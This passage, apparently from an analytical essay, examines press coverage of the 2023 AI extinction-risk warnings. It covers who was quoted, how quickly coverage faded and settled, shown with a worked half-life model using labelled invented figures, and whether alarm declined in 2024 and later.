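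Both accounts fit the extinction statement better than the pause letter. Signing the statement committed company heads to nothing specific, whereas the pause proposed in the letter would have stopped their companies' most valuable work. But a pause could have suited a latecomer, and Musk, who signed the letter, was planning a rival to ChatGPT at the time.

Defenders answer that many of the signatories were academics with no company to promote. The first eight names on the pause letter include three university computer scientists (Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman) and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The other four are Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the AI company Stability AI and the politician Andrew Yang. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement. Most of those who wrote about long-term risk in the Swedish opinion pages were mathematicians,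 economists and philosophers.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that companies invented the concern, but a weaker one to the complaint about journalism, because reporters didn't necessarily quote the people who signed. Half of those eight names belonged to academics, yet many headlines led with Musk. Comparing the academic share of the signatories with the academic share of the people quoted in reports on the letter would measure the gap, but no one seems to have done it. A university post also doesn't rule out a financial interest, as the Reuters Institute's figures on dual careers show. Vicsek and colleagues found that even university researchers often appeared in the news to describe systems they were developing.

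People with quite different politics object that existential risk crowds out other concerns. Nielsen describes the work of the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that some journalists divert attention from discrimination, inequality and AI's use of energy and water by putting possible extinction first. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a policy paper, also asserts that existential risk "gets most of the attention, while other risks are downplayed". Its authors worry that alarm will lead to strict rules that block useful inventions, whereas Gebru and her co-authors wanted more regulation of companies.

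"Most of the attention" is wrong if it refers to the number of articles, since Allaham and colleagues found a figure of 7 percent across 27 countries. Critics could reply that a few front-page stories can occupy ministers and editors more than hundreds of short reports. That may be true, but showing it would require evidence about ministers and editors.

Source counts can settle some of this dispute. So far, they show that people from companies received more space than academics or campaigners in The New York Times, but not in the German press. They can also show whether newspapers relied on a handful of famous people. In the German articles, most of the people quoted appeared only once.

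Counts of who was quoted can't show motives, and they are little help in judging whether a warning is correct. Grouping people by employer doesn't even separate those who warned about extinction from those who thought such warnings a distraction. In the scheme that Vicsek and colleagues used, Gebru, who thought them a distraction, counts as a former company employee because she once helped to lead Google's ethical AI team. Hinton, who warned about extinction, would be in the same category after he left Google in May 2023. Mitchell worked for the AI company Hugging Face when the pause letter came out, so a count by employer would group her with Altman.

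A high share of industry sources also supports opposite complaints. Nielsen and the Reuters Institute's researchers worried that such sources made coverage too rosy, while critics of the extinction statement worried that they made it too frightening. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to record where each quoted person worked and what that person said about extinction (that it is a serious risk, that it isn't, or nothing).

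### Sources before and after a single warning

No published study appears to compare the people quoted before and after any of the three warnings. Lüders and colleagues come nearest, because they report their German figures by month. At first, journalists most often quoted chatbot users and others affected by chatbots, who had no special expertise. In April 2023, the first full month after the pause letter, people who could build AI accounted for 35 percent of appearances and people who judged its consequences for 18 percent, while users and others affected fell to 15 percent. The researchers suggested that the letter might have led journalists to treat chatbots as a possible danger that needed expert assessment.

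The timing of the April shift fits the letter, but GPT-4 came out in mid-March and could also have sent reporters looking for experts. The shift was short-lived, and the mix of sources changed again between July and September, when people judging AI's consequences became the largest expert group. The researchers knew of no event that would explain this second change. If the mix can change that much for no apparent reason, the April shift is only weak evidence that the letter had an effect. The classification by expertise was also less reliable than the researchers wanted, and they called their conclusions from it tentative.

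Their articles were about text-generating AI, so the sample might be missing reports on the extinction statement that didn't discuss chatbots. They have put their data online. If the files include publication dates, someone could split the appearances at the date of each warning instead of by month.

There would probably be too few appearances to show much. A researcher needs roughly 350 appearances before the event and another 350 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the company share from 30 to 40 percent. The ten German titles produced 131 appearances in April 2023, or about 60 in two weeks. Comparing the two weeks on either side of the pause letter would require more than fifty such titles, and more still if the comparison included only articles about existential risk. Longer periods would supply more appearances, but any that ran past 1 May would also include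 coverage of Hinton's departure.

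## Measuring how fast coverage fell and whether it returned

No one appears to have published a rate at which news about the pause letter, Hinton's departure or the extinction statement faded. Several writers have said that coverage faded, and others that it came back, but they relied on impressions, web searches or counts of something broader. Daily counts are needed to measure how quickly each story dropped out of the news and, separately, whether coverage then settled above its old level.

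### The half-life and the floor

The floor is the level at which coverage settles after a spike, and the half-life is the time in which coverage above the floor falls by half. If P is the number of items on the peak day, F the floor and h the half-life in days, the number of items t days after the peak is

V(t) = F + (P − F) × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose an archive's daily count of existential-risk items peaks at 120, with a floor of 20 and a half-life of two days. The peak is 100 items above the floor, and that excess halves every two days. The count is therefore 70 two days after the peak, 45 after four days and 32.5 after six.

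A researcher who ignores the floor will calculate the wrong half-life. For example, if coverage falls from 120 items to 32.5 in six days, assuming a floor of zero gives a half-life of about 3.2 days.

| Days after the peak (all figures invented) | True curve, with a floor of 20 | Curve fitted to days 0 and 6 without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 70 | 78 |
| 4 | 45 | 50 |
| 6 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
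| 14 | 21 | 6 |

The false curve stays close to the true one for the first week, so a quick look at a graph might not reveal the mistake. By day 14, the false curve shows almost no coverage, while the archive still has 21 items a day. The error also grows with the length of the study. For the same story, comparing days 0 and 14 gives a false half-life of 5.5 days, and comparing days 0 and 30 gives 11.6 days.

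Three evenly spaced counts are enough in principle to calculate both the floor and the half-life. Coverage drops by 50 items between days 0 and 2 and by 25 between days 2 and 4, so the drop halves every two days. If it keeps halving, the later drops add up to another 25, and subtracting them from the day 4 count of 45 gives a floor of 20. But with 50 items on day 4 instead of 45, the same calculation gives a floor of 37, nearly double, and a half-life of 1.5 days. Three counts are therefore far too few in practice, and fitting the curve to every day over several weeks is much safer.

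Coverage can have a short half-life and still settle above its earlier level. If the archive had 12 items a day before the event and settles at 20, coverage has risen by two thirds, even if the spike had nearly disappeared within a week. The measured size of the rise, like that of the peak, depends on the choice of baseline.

### Where the seven-day figure comes from

In April 2023, shortly after the pause letter, campaigners who wanted more public concern about AI argued that the attention would soon be gone. They wrote that even the biggest news stories last a median of only seven days, so the best and maybe only way to keep AI safety in the news was to keep seeking interviews, debates and television slots. They had an obvious reason to stress urgency, since they were trying to persuade others to talk to the press.

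The figure comes from *The Lifespan of News Stories*, a project on American news in 2018 that the data visualisation firm Schema made with Google and the news site Axios. According to Axios' *What captured America's attention in 2018* (2019), the news cycles for some of the year's biggest moments lasted a median of seven days, from the first sign of unusual interest until Google searches subsided. The project measured searches rather than articles, and newspapers can keep publishing after readers stop searching.

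The claim changed as people repeated it. Owen (2019), writing for Harvard's Nieman Lab, explained that the data were Google searches, but the headline was that a typical big news story "lasted about 7 days". The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) called the median an average and described it as the time events held the public's attention. The average can be much higher than the median because a few stories last very long. Searches about the midterm elections, for example, stayed high for 43 days. If seven hypothetical stories lasted 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 14 and 43 days, their median would be 7 days and their average almost 12.

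Paluch's master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (2026), cites both the project and Owen's article for the statement that attention in the news is typically short-lived.

The seven-day figure also measures a story's whole life, which is much longer than its half-life. If a story peaks on its first day, and "over" means that a tenth of the excess remains, a life of seven days implies a half-life of about 2.1 days. If "over" means a twentieth, the half-life is 1.6 days. If the cut-off is a fixed number of items, bigger stories last longer even when the half-life is the same. For example, if stories have a half-life of two days and are over when they are down to five items above the floor, a story that starts 100 items above the floor lasts 8.6 days, and one that starts 400 above it lasts 12.6.

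The 2018 stories faded in different ways. *New project* (2019), by Alberto Cairo, who helped with the art direction, quotes a press release from Schema that describes four groups of stories with differently shaped search curves. PRSA noted that sudden events produced a quick spike and then a slower fall. Axios reported that interest in the shooting at the Capital Gazette newspaper vanished almost at once, while the migrant caravans held people's attention because Donald Trump kept talking about them before the elections. The caravan example gives some support to the campaigners' advice, although few campaigners can get into the news as easily as a president.

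The seven-day median can't be applied directly to the warnings of 2023. It summarises hurricanes, elections and shootings that were big enough to be selected afterwards, and it covers searches in one country in one year. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout the spring, so the same method might barely have detected interest in the extinction statement. At most, the project supports a rough expectation that interest in a single event usually fades within days or weeks.

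### The missing daily counts

Most of the available counts stop too early or are too coarse to show a story fading.

| Study | What it counts | How it groups the dates | End of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and Perkins | British headlines about AI | By month | 30 May 2023 |
| Horváthová | British search results on existential risk | By week | 30 May 2023 |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | English-language articles about AI | Before and after ChatGPT | 31 May 2023 |
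| Bruinsma and colleagues | Swedish opinion pieces about AI | As a running total | 25 October 2023 |
| Dubèl and colleagues | Dutch articles about ChatGPT | By month | October 2023 |
| García-Orosa and colleagues | Spanish statements about risks to civilisation | By month | November 2023 |

For the extinction statement, the first three collections have at most two days of coverage, and Corzo's engagement figures are hardly better. Horváthová's weekly results could show roughly how quickly coverage of the pause letter fell, but they include accidental matches, and she didn't calculate a rate. A running total like the one in the Swedish study can't go down, so a fall in coverage appears only as a flatter line. With 11 pieces on long-term risk in more than two decades, the line would be flat most of the time even without a fall.

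A researcher can't measure a half-life of a few days from monthly totals because the whole rise and fall can happen inside one month. Weekly totals are better. In the invented archive, if the peak falls on the first day of a week, the weekly totals are about 451, 168 and 142 items, against 140 in a week at the floor. The researcher could see from these totals that the story was mostly over after a week, but a small mistake about the floor would change the estimated half-life. If the researcher put the floor at 18 items a day instead of 20, the estimate from the first two weeks would be 2.4 days instead of 2.

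The Spanish counts establish that coverage fell. García-Orosa and colleagues found 31 statements about risks to civilisation and humanity in May 2023, and 54 in December to March and June to October combined. Even if all 54 had come after May, June to October would have averaged fewer than 11 a month, about a third of May's level, though June alone could still have been high. Whether coverage settled at a higher level than before the warnings depends on how the 54 statements divide between the two periods, and with numbers this small, a few articles could change the answer.

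Using daily counts from a newspaper archive, a researcher could track coverage of the Hinton story for 15 days before Altman's Senate testimony. If the excess coverage had a half-life of two days, less than 1 percent of it would be left by then, so the counts would cover nearly the whole decline. If the half-life were a week, 23 percent would be left, and the researcher would have to estimate the rest of the decline. The decline after the extinction statement is harder to measure because Matt Clifford's warning on British television followed within about a week.

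Moving averages, a common way to smooth daily counts, can make a story seem to fade more slowly than it did. A seven-day average smooths out weekend variation, but it also flattens the peak. If the invented archive also had 20 items a day before the event, averaging each day with the six before it would make coverage peak six days late, at 64 items instead of 120. The equivalent 30-day average would peak at 31.

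The date attached to each article can have a similar effect. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) built daily series from The Wall Street Journal, dating each article by when the newspaper last updated it. That suits a study of share prices well enough, but if editors corrected a report on the extinction statement three days after publishing it, the report would count as news from the later day.

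Old articles also disappear from the web. For their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues had links to 178,172 articles from January 2022 to October 2024 but could download only 31,252 (17.5 percent), because the other pages were gone or required payment or registration. If older pages vanish more often, a series built from the remaining ones would understate the spring 2023 peak compared with 2024. The collection covers nearly 17 months after the extinction statement, so it could still be useful for estimating a floor if the researcher checks how many articles from each month could be downloaded. The published analysis compares countries, and left-leaning with right-leaning outlets.

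### Whether the alarm fell in 2024

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who criticises journalists for putting extinction first, has reviewed AI news at the end of each year. She hoped for the decline she reports, since she writes a newsletter called *AI Panic* and calls people who warn about extinction "doomers". At the end of 2023 she wrote in Techdirt that doomsday theories had flooded newspapers' opinion sections, and predicted a backlash. A year later, in Techdirt's *2024*, she concluded that AI panic had "reached a peak and then fell down".

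She didn't count articles in either review, and her evidence for the fall is political. The lead author of the European Union's AI Act said the law's reach had ended up too broad, California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047, and the incoming Trump administration seemed less willing to listen to warnings. She also wrote that the panic "further flooded the zone" earlier in 2024, so even in her account it did not decline steadily from the summer of 2023. One reader commented under the article that the panic was, if anything, higher than before.

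A campaign can lose politically while getting plenty of coverage. The fight over SB 1047 gave reporters a reason to explain why the bill's supporters thought AI was dangerous. The count also includes articles that reject the idea of extinction, so the backlash may have added to the total. Weiss-Blatt could be right about the politics of 2024 but wrong about the amount of news, or right about both.

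Paluch's thesis covers the years needed to check, using 14,752 articles that 14 American outlets published between 2018 and 2024. A program scored how positive each article's tone was from its choice of words, and a second score compared hopeful and fearful words about the future. The tone score fell by 0.031 standard deviations a year, or about a fifth of a standard deviation over the seven years, while language about the future became slightly more hopeful.

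Neither trend can show whether there was a peak in 2023 or 2024. Paluch fitted a straight line to the seven years, which can't capture a rise followed by a fall. The shorter-term comparisons cover the 30 days before and after three OpenAI releases (GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT), but none of the three warnings. Existential risk is also too small a part of AI news to show up clearly in an average. If it appeared in about 3 percent of the articles, as in the 27-country collection, making those articles one standard deviation gloomier would lower the average by only 0.03 standard deviations.

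The choice of articles also makes changes in coverage harder to measure. Paluch left out opinion pieces, where Weiss-Blatt saw the flood of doomsday theories. The search also required the exact phrase "artificial intelligence". As Paluch points out, later articles may say "ChatGPT" or "generative AI" instead, and a count based on the older phrase could then fall just because the vocabulary changed. The data and scripts are public, so someone could plot the number of articles by month, but finding the ones about extinction would require returning to the texts.

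Jain and Ranganathan (2025), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media*, collected 22,230 articles from the AI pages of ten technology outlets, including Wired, TechCrunch and The Verge, up to July 2024. The outlets published about 155 articles a month from the start of 2016 to ChatGPT's release, and nearly 430 a month afterwards. The monthly total rose and fell through 2023 and peaked in May 2024, a year after Hinton left Google, before falling in June and July.

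AI news in the technology press had not faded by the spring of 2024. The two months of decline after its peak are too few to establish a new trend, and nothing in the counts connects the decline with extinction risk. On 13 April 2024, only weeks before that peak, The GDELT Project noted that OpenAI had largely faded from television news. Both observations can be true, because one is about a company's name on television and the other is about AI articles on specialist websites.

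Jain and Ranganathan also used software to sort the articles into topics, and none of the topics they discuss is existential risk. "Governance and regulation" became more prominent after ChatGPT's release, while a topic they called "future/philosophy" disappeared. Journalists may still have written about humanity's future after that topic disappeared. The software produced a limited number of topics for each period, so a subject that takes up a few percent of the articles may not get its own topic.

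Their figures for tone are no better as a test, because negative articles about AI can just as easily concern copyright, layoffs or disappointing products. The average article was 67 percent positive in April 2024 but more than half negative by July. If negative language were a sign of panic, panic would have grown that summer while the number of articles fell.

The longest data series covers The Wall Street Journal. Shen counted articles that contained at least one AI term and at least one word such as "risk", "threat" or "fear". Their share of the newspaper's articles rose about 25-fold, from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022. By this measure, concern about AI did not return to its old level.

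Much of that growth has little to do with extinction. The two words could appear anywhere in an article, so a report on a bank's lending risks that mentioned its AI software would count. Shen then sorted the articles by type of risk. The largest peaks in 2024 and 2025 were in the series on social and environmental harm. They concerned data centres' electricity use, water use and carbon emissions, and the few permanent jobs they create. The category for AI safety and system failures had no series of its own, even though one of the articles has the headline "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". The lowest level of coverage of AI risk in general is much higher than before, but the figures don't show whether the same is true of existential risk.

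News about ChatGPT seems to have settled too. The GDELT Project's *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* describes 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after the chatbot's launch. Coverage first focused on the product's novelty and then stabilised, with much of it about education, professional roles and governance. This is consistent with a floor in coverage, although the articles were about a product rather than a danger.

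These collections are also a poor test of the campaigners' prediction. Testing whether attention depends on people seeking it would require recording when campaigners gave interviews and comparing that with coverage that arose without them. The Spanish figures fit the campaigners' view that attention would fade after the spring, but later events fit less well with the idea that only campaigners could bring it back.

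### Later surges

The British summit at Bletchley Park and the crisis on OpenAI's board were about two weeks apart in November 2023. The Spanish count for that month was 42 statements, more than in April or May. No other published count shows such coverage falling after the spring and then rising above its spring level. Part of the rise may be due to the breadth of the category, which includes autonomous weapons and disinformation, both natural subjects for reports on a summit.

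The two events are difficult to compare in other data. The board crisis stands out in the television counts, but reporters could cover it as a fight over control of a company without mentioning extinction. In Shen's series for The Wall Street Journal, the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the summit, contributed to a peak in news about "misinformation". The articles counted in that series are mainly about politics and regulation, so the summit appears under "misinformation" even though much of it was about catastrophic risks.

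A new surge can badly distort an estimate of the floor. Suppose the invented example runs in months instead of days, with a peak of 120 items in May, a floor of 20 and a half-life of one month. June would have 70 items, July 45, August 32.5, September 26 and October 23. If an unrelated event raised November to 110, an average of August to October would put the floor at 27, but an average of September to November would put it at 53, nearly half the peak.

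One solution is to give each event its own term. For two events the formula becomes

V(t) = F + A₁ × 2^(−(t − t₁)/h₁) + A₂ × 2^(−(t − t₂)/h₂)

A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of items that the events add at their peaks, t₁ and t₂ are the dates of those peaks, and each term is zero before its peak date. The half-lives can differ because coverage of a resignation and coverage of a summit may fade at different speeds. With enough events, the formula can fit almost any series, so the researcher should choose the events before looking at the counts.

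Frequent events can also raise average coverage without raising the floor. A spike like the one in the original invented example, which starts 100 items above the floor and halves every two days, adds about 340 items. If one such event happens every 30 days, the yearly average is about 31 items a day. If one happens every 15 days, the average is about 43. In both cases the floor is 20 items a day, and coverage of each event falls at the same rate as before. Comparing the quietest weeks of each year would help to distinguish routine coverage from coverage of frequent events.

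In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wrote that 2025 had seen a "dramatic resurgence" of existential-risk claims. The two main examples are *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, thinks such claims lack evidence and distract people from the power of large technology companies. The paper argues against the two works and contains no count of news about them. Such a resurgence may well have brought more news coverage, but how much more is unknown.

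More warnings followed in 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. There seems to be no published count of the coverage of either event. Because some of the same names were in the news in spring 2023, an archive search for "open letter", "AI" and "Musk" without an end date could now return articles about both years. Ending the series in October 2023, before the British summit, would be the safest way to estimate how low coverage fell after the extinction statement, although it leaves only five months of data.
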